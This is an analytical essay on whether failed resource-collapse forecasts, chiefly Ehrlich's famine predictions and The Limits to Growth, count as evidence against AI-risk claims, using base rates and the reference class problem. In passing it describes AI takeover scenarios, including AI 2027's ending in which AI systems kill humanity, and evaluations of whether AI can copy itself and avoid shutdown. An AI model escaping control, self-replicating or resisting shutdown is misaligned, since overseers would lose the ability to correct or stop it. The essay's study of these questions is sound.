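# Do failed resource-collapse forecasts count as evidence against AI risk?

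## The argument, the two sets of forecasts, and what became of them

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, a number of scientists made resource-collapse forecasts, warning that population or consumption would outrun food, minerals, energy or the earth's capacity to absorb pollution, causing mass death or economic collapse. The best-known forecasts came from Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who expected mass famine within a decade, and from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose book *The Limits to Growth* used a computer model to trace how growth might end. The famines Ehrlich predicted did not happen, and critics of later alarms have cited him ever since.

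One of those later alarms concerns artificial intelligence. Some AI researchers and writers hold that advanced AI systems may escape human control and cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human power. Critics of this AI-risk claim often reply with Ehrlich. Set out in premises, the reply is:

1. Resource-collapse forecasts came from qualified experts, who stated them with confidence.
2. The forecasts were wrong.
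3. AI-risk claims resemble them.
4. So AI-risk claims are probably wrong.

The second premise is less certain than it looks, because the old forecasters made very different claims, and some of their deadlines are still decades away.

### The argument in use

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) comes close to the bare form of the argument. The essay opens with Ehrlich's line "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come" and invites the reader to guess that it belongs to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who had just written in *Time* that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI is the death of everyone on Earth. It concludes that history will prove Yudkowsky just as wrong, because his tone and certainty resemble Ehrlich's. It also argues that fear of overpopulation led to forced sterilisation in India and the one-child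 policy in China, and compares these measures to Yudkowsky's proposal that governments track advanced chips and destroy rogue data centres by airstrike.

Some of the arguments in the Pessimists Archive essay do not depend on Ehrlich. The essay objects that chess, Yudkowsky's favourite illustration of a contest with a superior machine, is a bounded game that a computer can play against itself millions of times, and that the returns to greater intelligence may diminish. These are arguments about AI, and they need to be considered separately from the claim that a failed forecast about famine makes a forecast about AI less likely to come true.

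A broader version appears in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary by James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Lewis calls AI the latest in a series of panics, all of which proved wrong. He treats the AI claim as false, not just less credible, and asks only why people make it. His list includes a 1964 *New Republic* article announcing an age of famine, early-1970s claims that the earth could not sustain four billion people, peak oil, and the zombie apocalypse, though the last was never a forecast. It also includes a pundit's 2019 statement that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. Lewis counts this as wrong because Covid-19 killed 7 million people over three years. That is roughly the official count of confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization's 2022 estimate of excess deaths was about 15 million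 for 2020 and 2021 alone, which is much closer to what the pundit predicted.

Lewis makes an exception for nuclear war, which he holds was a real existential threat even though no such war took place. He is surely right, but this weakens his argument. If a catastrophe can be a real danger and still not happen, then the fact that it didn't happen does not by itself show that the people who warned of it were foolish. This point applies less to Ehrlich, who said that famine was coming, not just that it was a danger.

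Ehrlich's death in March 2026, at 93, renewed discussion of his record. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* collects many of the figures the second premise relies on, but does not discuss AI.

### Base rates and the outside view

A homeowner can estimate how long a kitchen renovation will take by listing the steps, guessing a duration for each and adding them up, or by ignoring the details of the project and asking how long other people's renovations took. Psychologists, most prominently Daniel Kahneman, call the first method the inside view and the second the outside view. They recommend the outside view as a check because people who reason only from their own plan tend to overlook what will go wrong.

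The outside view needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one that their outcomes inform its probability. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the event happened. If eight of ten comparable kitchen projects ran late, 80% is a sensible starting figure for the chance that the eleventh will, before anyone considers the builder. Pooling means counting two kinds of forecast as members of one reference class. The argument from Ehrlich pools AI-risk claims with past predictions of catastrophe, which gives a base rate near zero. Yudkowsky's argument for expecting extinction is instead mostly inside view, because he reasons from how people build AI systems to what those systems would do.

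With kitchens, the reference class is fairly obvious and the outcomes are easy to check. Both are harder with forecasts of catastrophe. The outcomes have to be settled first, because nobody can compute a base rate without deciding which forecasts failed. A workable rule is to count a forecast as failed only if its date has passed, its conditions held and the event did not happen. A forecast whose date lies ahead is open, and one whose conditions never came about is untested. A warning that prompted preventive action is hard to classify, because that action may be why the event did not happen.

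### Ehrlich's famines

Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that it was too late to prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. Programmes to grow more food might save many lives, he wrote, but without population control they would only postpone the disaster. He expected that the outcome would probably be clear within nine years.

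These sentences are unusually easy to grade because they specify an event, a scale and a decade. The forecast was also unconditional, since Ehrlich wrote that no programme begun at that point would avert the famine. His defenders therefore can't excuse it by saying that the high-yielding grains of the Green Revolution averted the famine and that he could not have foreseen this.

The death rate is the cleanest test. According to Reason, it fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 per 1,000 in 2023. Over roughly the same period, the undernourished share of people in developing countries fell from 37% to 8.2%, average life expectancy rose from 57 years to 73, and population grew from 3.5 billion to 8.3 billion. There were famines in the 1970s, including in Bangladesh and the Sahel, but estimates of the deaths are in the millions, not hundreds of millions. Ordinary hunger doesn't account for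 the difference either. Ehrlich estimated that at least 3.5 million people a year were starving to death in 1968, which would be 35 million over a decade. To reach even 200 million, the lowest figure that fits "hundreds of millions", annual deaths would have had to rise about sixfold almost at once.

In the revised edition of *The Population Bomb* (1971), Ehrlich predicted the same starvation "in the 1970s and 1980s", doubling the original window. Forecasters ought to update, so widening the window after three years was not dishonest in itself, but he left the rest of the prediction unchanged and made it with no less certainty. The predicted starvation had not happened by the end of 1989, when the wider window closed. Pessimists Archive reports that Ehrlich at 90 still regarded the wrong dates as his only error.

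His other much-quoted forecast, the remark about fifteen years, comes from a television interview that an article in *The Nation* places in the late 1960s. *Notes on "The Limits to Growth" and surrounding material*, a forum post, reproduces the fuller wording, in which Ehrlich defined "the end" as "an utter breakdown of the capacity of the planet to support humanity". Pessimists Archive leaves out this definition, which makes the line sound more like a prediction of extinction than it was. The forecast was still wrong, because when the fifteen years ended, in the first half of the 1980s, the planet was supporting well over a billion more people than when he spoke.

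Ehrlich also lost a bet on metal prices with the economist Julian Simon. Reason cites failed forecasts by others in the 1970s that gave dates for species loss. In one, S. Dillon Ripley, then secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, predicted that 75 to 80% of animal species would be extinct by 1995. A sceptic can fairly count these alongside the resource-collapse forecasts, though they are not strictly of that kind. In both cases, qualified people made near-term, numerical predictions of disaster with little sign of doubt, and the disasters did not happen.

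### What *The Limits to Growth* did and did not claim

Critics tend to mention *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) alongside Ehrlich. The book reported on work for the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and officials. Its model, World3, simulated population, industry, food, resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. The main conclusion was that if the growth trends of the time continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within the next hundred years, and the most probable result would be a "rather sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity". The second conclusion was that people could change those trends and settle into a stable state that met everyone's basic needs.

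Meadows and colleagues stated that none of their computer outputs was a prediction. They explained that someone who throws a ball into the air knows it will rise, slow down and fall, even without being able to calculate where or when it will land. They claimed only that general kind of knowledge. They deliberately left the vertical scales off their graphs and said that the exact timing of events in the standard run (the scenario with no great change in behaviour) was not meaningful.

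Meadows and colleagues did make conditional forecasts, although the *Notes* finds few if any strong claims in their book and treats its scenarios as something like thought experiments. They wrote, "with some confidence", that without major change in the system the growth of population and industry "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest", which means by about 2072. They added that they had picked the most optimistic value wherever they were in doubt. They judged growth followed by collapse to be the system's basic behaviour under every assumption they had tested up to that point, including generous ones about technology. They also expected most of the important minerals to be extremely costly in a hundred years' time, regardless of new discoveries or substitution, if demand kept growing exponentially. The Club of Rome made a looser forecast in its summary of the book,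 writing that the earth probably cannot support the growth rates of 1972 "much beyond the year 2100, if that long".

In every scenario graph in the book, the turning points come after 2000. The book does not claim that the world would run out of resources or collapse by then, although many people remember it that way. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, traces the error to a 1972 review in which Passell, Roberts and Ross wrote that the book predicted depletion by 1990. The United Nations Environment Programme was still repeating the error thirty years later. It still circulates today; Reason, for example, describes the book as projecting "imminent economic collapse".

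The misreading comes from one long table, and Meadows and colleagues bear some of the blame for it. The table lists how many years the known reserves of 19 minerals and fuels would last. Petroleum gets 31 years at constant consumption and 20 if consumption keeps growing at its average rate; gold gets 11 and 9. A reader who skips the column headings will take the table to mean that oil runs out around 1990. But known reserves are only what prospectors have found so far, and the next column, which assumes five times as much, gives petroleum 50 years. Below the table, Meadows and colleagues warned that actual availability would depend on far more complicated factors than either the constant-consumption or the growing-consumption figure could express. The Conversation's *Planetary boundaries, Limits to Growth and the climate debate* defends them by attributing the depletion figures to the US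 Bureau of Mines. This is only partly right, because the reserves and growth rates came mainly from the Bureau, but Meadows and colleagues calculated the shorter lifetimes themselves.

Under the coding rule, *The Limits to Growth* is open. Its forecast is conditional on growth continuing unchanged, and population growth may be ceasing to meet that condition. Meadows and colleagues mention an expected population of seven billion by 2000, but the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Reason cites United Nations projections in which population peaks at just over 10 billion around 2080, and more than half of all countries already have fertility below replacement. If population growth tails off because families choose to have fewer children, the population side of the forecast will go untested. Industrial growth still meets the condition well enough for the forecast to matter.

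### Comparisons with later data

Several researchers have tried to test the forecasts before the predicted dates arrive by checking which scenario the world has been following. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three of the original twelve scenarios and found that the data most closely matched the standard run, which ends in collapse through resource depletion. Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, reached the same result with about forty years of data.

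Herrington used a 2004 revision of the model, with ten variables and four scenarios. The first was the standard run. The second doubled the supply of resources and collapsed from pollution instead. The third assumed exceptional technical progress, which leads to declines late in the period but no collapse. The fourth added changed social priorities, and the world stabilises. To count as a close fit on a variable, a scenario had to come within 20% of the observed level, within 50% of its rate of change, and within 20% on a measure of average error. The two best matches this time were the double-resources and high-technology scenarios, not the standard run. Both show growth in food, industrial output and welfare halting within a decade or so of the study, but only the double-resources scenario goes on to collapse.

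In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) used a computer to search for values of 35 model parameters that better fit fifty years of data. The average error was 18% lower than in the standard run, and the improved model still overshot and collapsed from resource depletion, this time between 2024 and 2030, a period that has already begun. They caution that the timing of the peak "cannot be relied upon", so the absence of a collapse by 2031 would count against the result without strictly refuting it.

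This exercise may add little to the original model. The fit improved overall but got worse on three of the eight measures: food, human welfare and non-renewable resources. The worse fit on resources is awkward because resource depletion causes the model's collapse. The search also produced some odd values, such as labour-force participation of 102% and a delay of more than 110 years, up from 20, before pollution takes effect. Nebel and colleagues cite a fall in the Human Development Index from 2019 and a rise in the world death rate in 2020 as signs that the turn may have begun. Those were pandemic years, and the paper lists Covid-19 among the short-term shocks that the model cannot reproduce.

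Herrington reviews older criticisms of the model's structure. The economists Robert Solow and Carl Kaysen objected that World3 had no mechanism for rising prices to encourage substitutes, and others showed that small changes to some parameters could shift a scenario's path considerably. Turner reran the model with those changes and found that the paths moved but still ended in overshoot and collapse. His reruns are a fair response to the criticism about sensitivity, but they don't address the one about prices, which concerns what the model leaves out.

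A more serious problem for all the comparisons is that the curves in every scenario rise at first and stay fairly close together until about 2020. Herrington reports that even the stabilising scenario, the worst match of her four, was often not yet far from the data in absolute terms. Extrapolating the trend of the 1960s would also have predicted rising population and output through 2000, without implying any collapse afterwards. Agreement with the rising part of the curves is therefore very weak evidence about the later fall, which is the forecast at issue. Both Meadows et al. and Nebel et al. concede that the model is valid only up to the point where growth ends.

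The studies also disagree about what would cause the collapse. Resources run out in Turner's best match and the recalibrated model, while pollution causes the collapse in Herrington's scenario. According to Herrington, Jørgen Randers, one of the original authors, had already accepted that fossil fuels in particular had proved more plentiful than the 1972 standard run assumed, and had come to expect greenhouse gases to halt growth instead. Sympathisers correctly reply that the title says "limits", in the plural, and that the second scenario of 1972 already showed pollution becoming the limit when resources were abundant. But this means that the failure of any one limit to bind will never count against the thesis. A critic may reasonably consider that a weakness, even if nobody can yet show that the thesis is wrong.

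### The AI forecasts, in the same form

Three statements represent the AI side. The first is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that every human will die if anyone uses anything like present methods and understanding to build artificial superintelligence, a system better than humans at practically every mental task. They are close to certain of this, but they decline to say when it will happen.

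In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no date or probability, so someone who thought extinction 2% likely could have signed it, as did Yudkowsky, who considers it far more likely.

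*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is the most specific of the three. It describes the next few years almost month by month. AI systems take over AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows around the end of that year. The scenario then has two endings. In one, the developers race ahead and the systems kill humanity in 2030. In the other, the developers slow down and people keep control. The authors presented the scenario as plausible, with 2027 as the most likely single year and their median dates somewhat later.

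| Forecast | Event | Date | Severity | Conditions | Stated confidence | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich, famines (1968) | Mass starvation, rising world death rate | 1970s; the 1971 edition adds the 1980s | Hundreds of millions dead | None | Near-certain | Failed |
| Ehrlich, "fifteen years" remark (late 1960s) | Planet loses its capacity to support humanity | Early to mid-1980s | Worldwide breakdown | None stated | Flat assertion | Failed |
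| Meadows and colleagues (1972) | Growth ends, then population and industry decline | About 2072; model runs to 2100 | Sudden, uncontrollable decline; no death toll | Growth trends continue unchanged | End of growth "certainly"; collapse "most probable" | Open |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Superintelligence kills everyone | None | Extinction | Someone builds it with methods like today's | Near-certain, given the condition | Open; condition not met |
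| Extinction statement (2023) | None forecast; names a risk | None | Extinction | None | None given | Cannot fail as a forecast |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Superintelligence, then takeover in one of two endings | End of 2027; 2030 for the takeover | Extinction in one ending | Developers race ahead | One plausible path | Open |

Only two forecasts in the table have failed, and both came from one man reasoning from one mechanism. That is little evidence for a failure rate, though a sceptic can add the *New Republic*'s claim about an age of famine and Ripley's about vanished species. The failed forecasts gave a near date and a definite scale, with no conditions. None of the three AI statements combines these features. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is more like *The Limits to Growth*, whose outcome is still unknown. Both are forecasts of what will happen if a condition holds, though Yudkowsky and Soares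 set no deadline. The extinction statement names a risk but makes no forecast. *AI 2027* gives near dates, but only as part of one plausible path, and only one of its two endings is a catastrophe. Critics could easily misreport it, as they did *The Limits to Growth*, by claiming in January 2028 that it had predicted extinction by then.

The closest Yudkowsky has come to a dated forecast like Ehrlich's is his remark, quoted by Pessimists Archive, that children conceived in 2022 have "a fair chance" of "living to see kindergarten". Those children will reach kindergarten age in about 2028. Most of them will presumably survive until then, which would make the remark look bad. But saying that children have a fair chance of surviving does not predict that they will die, so the coding rule could not count the remark as a failed forecast.

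This is what annoys the sceptics. Pessimists Archive quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, asking how many years the world has to go on not ending before the prophet admits that his reason was wrong. The essay asks the same question, rhetorically, of Yudkowsky. It is a good question for anyone who names a decade, but the passage of time is the wrong test of a conditional claim, because years without superintelligence give us little evidence about what superintelligence would do. The claim by Yudkowsky and Soares would be wrong if someone built such a system with roughly present methods and people were still alive and in charge some years later. The sceptics still have something of a point, because nobody has fixed the level of ability at which a system counts as superintelligent, and a believer could say of each harmless new model that it was not yet the one he meant.

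## How to decide whether two forecasts are comparable

The sceptic's third premise is that AI-risk claims resemble the failed famine forecasts. They do in some ways, as any two forecasts of disaster do, but it is hard to tell whether a given resemblance makes the failure of one forecast evidence about the other. Philosophers and statisticians have argued about the general form of this problem, known as the reference class problem, since the nineteenth century.

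### One case, many classes

Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, illustrates the reference class problem with Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually aren't. Someone who knew nothing else about Nixon would therefore conclude that he was probably a pacifist if they went by Quakers, and probably not if they went by Republicans. More data on either group wouldn't resolve the conflict, because both frequencies could already be accurate.

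The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* in 1866. Any individual has indefinitely many properties, so it belongs to indefinitely many classes, and the frequency of an event may differ in each. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher who defined probability as frequency, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Nixon that would be Republican Quakers, if there are reliable statistics on them. The advice is little help with AI because the narrowest class, machines more capable than their builders at practically everything, has no members yet, and broadening the class until it has some brings in cases less like the one at issue.

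Hájek's argument in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) implies that calling the probability of an AI catastrophe a degree of belief, rather than a frequency, does not avoid the need to choose a reference class. An account of probability that guides people's beliefs has to tell them which features of a case to take into account, and different choices lead to different numbers. The AI-risk claim also concerns a single event, and *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that purely statistical tools cannot solve the problem for an individual prediction, although it shrinks for someone who makes a great many predictions at once.

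### Four classes for AI

AI risk belongs to at least four classes, and each suggests a different probability.

Sceptics prefer to group AI risk with failed doom warnings. The broadest version of this grouping comes from an old dispute on Less Wrong, a forum that hosted much of the early argument about AI risk. A member writing as taw put the idea of a coming intelligence explosion in the class "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", with an alleged success rate of 0%. Judged by that record, the AI-risk claim is almost certainly false.

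A sceptic can also treat AI as one more new technology, and expect patterns of innovation to repeat and approaches that worked in other sectors to work for AI. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) finds this argument repeatedly in the sceptical literature. No technology has wiped out humanity so far, so the class of new technologies suggests a low probability of extinction, but not of serious harm. Leaded petrol, for example, poisoned children for decades before governments banned it. Someone who reasons from this class should expect damage and then repair, which is much more worrying than taw's answer.

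People who worry about AI risk prefer to compare AI to the arrival of a more capable species. Large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, although elephants and rhinos survive in Africa and Asia. Less capable species often go extinct in such cases, so under this comparison the estimated probability of extinction starts high.

Comparing AI with accidents in complex systems gives a figure in between. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA had dismissed warnings against the launch from Roger Boisjoly and other engineers. It lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1.5%. This class of accidents includes some that people correctly warned about, but they usually leave people alive to find the fault and fix it.

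People often choose between these classes by assuming an answer to the question the class was supposed to settle. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which finds no close analogies for estimating the risk, reports that Field found two camps among AI experts. One sees AI as a controllable tool and puts the risk low, while the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent and puts the risk high. The first view groups AI with earlier technologies and the second with invading species, so choosing either class assumes an answer to whether people can control advanced AI, which is what the two camps disagree about.

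There is some direct evidence that the camps start from different classes. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It followed up a 2022 forecasting tournament that had revealed a large gap between AI experts and generalist forecasters. In April and May 2023, 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant 31.

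The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both also expected powerful AI, putting the chance that it outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 at about 90%. Near-term facts wouldn't close the gap either. One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to remove only about 5% of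 the disagreement. The groups had different starting points. The sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group on what happened to large mammals. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the sceptics gave a median answer of 2450 and the concerned group 2045.

Twenty-two people chosen because they disagree can't represent experts at large, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, helped to find the concerned participants. The groups also differed in how far they trusted long theoretical arguments, so the class they started from is only part of the explanation. More importantly for the argument from Ehrlich, slow change is a different class from failed doom warnings. Slow change makes a catastrophe before 2100 unlikely but allows for one later. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics'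 median probability of some severe harm from AI was 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%. A critic who uses Ehrlich against AI risk therefore can't simply cite the sceptics' 0.12% as support.

### A test of relevance

Someone who estimates the price of a house from recent sales looks at houses with the same number of bathrooms and ignores the owners' eye colour, which doesn't affect the price. Franklin proposes, as a general solution, that the right class of cases to compare is the one defined by the features that affect how often the outcome occurs. A computer can find those features from thousands of house sales, but a handful of failed forecasts is too few, so someone has to work out why each one failed.

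This suggests that a shared feature justifies pooling AI-risk claims with resource-collapse forecasts only if it helps explain why those forecasts failed. Differences between the two rule out pooling only if they mean that explanation doesn't apply to the AI-risk claims.

A similarity between two forecasts matters if it helps explain why the earlier one failed. Ehrlich and Yudkowsky both wrote books for the general public with frightening titles, but that similarity is irrelevant because the famines Ehrlich predicted would not have happened even if *The Population Bomb* had had a duller title. His forecast failed in large part because he badly underestimated how far farmers and plant breeders would raise yields. If AI-risk claims similarly underestimate how people respond to danger, that similarity is relevant.

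Differences need the same scrutiny. Famine involves crops and AI involves software, but that difference doesn't affect the explanation for why the famine forecast failed, because people might respond just as well to a danger from software. A difference would matter if it made the response that prevented the famine unavailable. Farmers could see the price of grain, had years to react, and could plant again after a failed season. If a dangerous AI system gave its developers no such chances, the farmers' success would be little reason to expect the developers to cope. Deciding whether AI is like that requires evidence about AI, which Ehrlich's record doesn't provide.

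An explanation of a failed forecast can address the event, such as why the famine did not come, or the forecaster, such as why Ehrlich was so sure it would. Two forecasts have a mechanism-level similarity if the harm would come about in similar ways and could be stopped by similar things. They have a forecaster-level similarity if the people issuing the warnings are similar, reason in similar ways and are rewarded for similar things.

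Similarity between forecasters and similarity between mechanisms support different conclusions. Suppose that AI researchers warn of doom for the same bad reasons as Ehrlich, perhaps because alarming predictions win attention and nobody is penalised for being wrong. A listener should then give their warnings little weight, but that only returns her to what she would have thought without them. It doesn't give her a reason to believe the opposite. Similarity between mechanisms can give her one, because if the forces that prevented mass famine also act on AI, that is a reason to expect a good outcome, no matter who is issuing the warnings.

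Pessimists Archive compares Yudkowsky's tone and certainty with Ehrlich's, which is a similarity between the forecasters. The comparison partly passes the test, since overconfidence plausibly helps explain Ehrlich's missed deadlines. It is a fair reason to distrust Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but it can't show that he will be wrong, because that depends on what AI systems do.

A defender of the outside view will object that this rule brings back the inside view. Base rates were supposed to stop people from reasoning about the details, because anyone with a favourite catastrophe can find some difference and claim that the reason earlier forecasts failed doesn't apply this time. The risk is real, and the best protection is to work out why the old forecasts failed from the history of food and minerals before looking at AI. But nobody can avoid judging which features matter. Someone who classes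 AI with failed prophecies rather than with invading species has already made that judgement, without having to defend it.

### How far to trust base rates

Much of the case for starting from base rates comes from Kahneman and Lovallo (1993). *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* argues that decision makers tend to see their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. This is a reason not to take a month-by-month story like *AI 2027* at face value. But the bias is towards optimism about plans, so it also applies to AI developers' plan to keep advanced systems under control. Plans usually go worse than planners expect, which suggests that this one will too, so the same research also supports concern about AI risk.

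Philip Tetlock, the political scientist who identified the superforecasters, also recommends starting with the base rate. In *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*, Tetlock and Gardner (2015) argue that uniqueness is a matter of degree, and that forecasters should ask how often things of this sort happen in situations of this sort. They describe how Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, doubled his employees' estimates of how long a task would take and moved to the next unit of time, so that an hour became two days. But they add that he would have changed this correction for an employee who delivered on time. They think forecasters should start with the base rate and adjust it for later evidence. They also advise against wasting time on questions where no method beats chance, and the probability of human extinction by 2100 may be one of those.

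Yudkowsky accepts that base rates work for students who underestimate how long their homework will take, because their next essay closely resembles many earlier ones. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he cites Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. He sees no comparable set of past cases for self-improving AI. The economist Robin Hanson had grouped AI with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought faster growth, and had projected that the next such change would make the economy double every week or two. Yudkowsky answers that he could just as easily group AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design. He calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", and prefers to reason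 from causes and settle for weak, vague predictions.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and was not trying to end the conversation. He sees inside and outside views as a continuum, and thinks the issue is how well grounded each side's abstractions are. Yudkowsky relies on "intelligence" and "self-improving", so Hanson asked him to look at how others had fared using those abstractions. This challenge is fair because causal reasoning also has a track record, which includes Ehrlich's famine forecast, in which he reasoned from births to food supply to starvation.

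Yudkowsky offers a useful test: the past cases should be at least as similar to the new case as they are to one another. Resource-collapse forecasts fail it, because a forecast about grain is much closer to a forecast about oil than either is to a claim about AI. If a sceptic widened the class to include coffee, peak oil and the zombie apocalypse, AI would no longer stand out, but the class would be too varied to provide much evidence about any one of its members.

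Some of the confusion comes from the term "outside view". The EA Forum's reference entry *Inside vs. outside view* notes that people use it for more than one contrast. It cites a June 2021 post in which Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, proposed that people stop using the term. He had heard them apply it to trend extrapolation, deference to experts, corrections for bias and plain suspicion of weird ideas, and he thought they were treating experimental evidence for reference classes as support for all of these. He didn't object to the methods, but he wanted people to name the one they were using. Most versions of the argument from Ehrlich have no dataset behind them, so under Kokotajlo's proposal they would count as analogies, some of them combined with suspicion of weird ideas.

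Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that extinction from AI has no usable reference class. They grant that this is a matter of degree, and quote Tetlock's remark that a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent in 2015, could still be classed with failed negotiations or forced currency conversions. But they consider AI extinction far more unusual. They examine animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, and conclude that none of these provides any information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

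Narayanan and Kapoor use this argument against people who give high probabilities of doom. If it is right, sceptics cannot cite the failed forecasts of famine in the 1970s as evidence about losing control of superintelligent AI either. Narayanan and Kapoor also observe that we would not believe a prediction of alien landings just because the forecaster had a good record with elections. By the same reasoning, Ehrlich's bad record with famines does not discredit someone else's prediction about AI.

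Sceptics can still appeal to the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments must be able to justify costly measures to the public, and that guesses about extinction don't meet that standard. This is a serious argument, and it doesn't depend on Ehrlich's failed forecasts. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. When doing nothing is one of the options, people have to choose using whatever imprecise and contested probabilities they have.

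### Hand-picked failures

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs about reasoning and AI, argues that a single failed warning shows only that some warnings fail, which everyone already knew. He says critics who bring up overpopulation, global cooling or the fear of coffee picked those cases because the warnings failed. He compares this to arguing that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. Anyone searching for points in Russia's favour was bound to find at least one, so the tanks are almost no evidence that it will win. People have also worried too little about some dangers, including tobacco, leaded petrol, OxyContin and the tensions in Europe before 1914. To use past false alarms as a reason for calm, a sceptic would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has done this or could.

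Alexander admits that his own side does the same thing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, tells how Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out the principle of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that one expert was wrong to call one thing impossible, which Alexander concedes is not much better than the argument about coffee.

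Deciding which warnings failed can also be difficult. The blogger algon33 points out that many of the warnings people now laugh at were partly right. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and coffee houses did produce revolutionaries. Ehrlich's famine forecasts still failed, but this is a reason to distrust any list on which every old fear looks ridiculous.

The sceptic's best reply is to define the class so tightly that nobody can select examples to suit their argument. OxyContin and tobacco killed many people but did not threaten civilisation, and several of Alexander's examples are dangers that people overlooked rather than warnings that came true. The sceptic could limit the class to public forecasts in which a qualified expert predicted worldwide collapse or mass death by a given date. They could then try to count every such forecast, including those that came true, and would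 very probably find more failures than successes.

A count of failed extinction forecasts would mean less than it seems to, because a correct one would leave nobody to record it. Many people would have survived the famines Ehrlich forecast and could have confirmed that he was right, so his failure is better evidence about expert alarm than any number of failed prophecies of the end of the world. But the tighter definition also limits the sceptic's argument, because a poor record for dated forecasts is a good reason to doubt the timetable in *AI 2027* but has much less bearing on the undated, conditional claim by Yudkowsky and Soares.

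## Whether the same errors of judgment produced both warnings

The best argument for grouping AI-risk claims with resource-collapse forecasts is that the same habits of mind, and the same rewards for alarming the public, may have led forecasters to issue both warnings.

Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies society and industry, makes this argument in his essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026). He thinks that for about a century the public has been far more ready to believe in technological doom than events have justified. After the First World War, politicians and writers across the West expected new weapons to destroy civilisation. Later generations expected the same of radioactive fallout, overpopulation, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming. In his account, every fear that caught on went through much the same stages, and fear of AI is going through them now.

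### From possible to imminent

The process starts with a sound argument that disaster is possible. Enough radioactive cobalt, spread evenly over the earth, would kill everyone outside a shelter. An industrial society that ran out of coal in the 1860s would have stopped functioning. Arguments like these did not cause Ehrlich's failure. He was right that a finite planet can't feed an unlimited number of people. Anyone who dismissed every warning that began from such a premise would also dismiss the true ones.

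Some of the same intellectuals then argue that the disaster could come within a decade or two. Landau-Taylor believes that their reasoning becomes less rigorous at this point, and that ideology and psychological pressure partly take the place of argument. This fairly describes Ehrlich's mistake. Population growth alone did not imply famine in the 1970s, and he was far too confident that farmers could not keep up.

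The same charge fits some AI forecasts. Landau-Taylor cites a 2020 report in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when transformative AI would arrive by comparing computers with brains. Cotra admitted she had assumed a "relatively unrealistic" path because it was simpler to analyse. But his charge is about timing. He treats the danger of superhuman machines as an old and obvious idea, and thinks the new claim from today's worriers is that such machines are near. Yudkowsky and Soares give no date, so their argument can't be faulted for leaping from "possible" to "soon".

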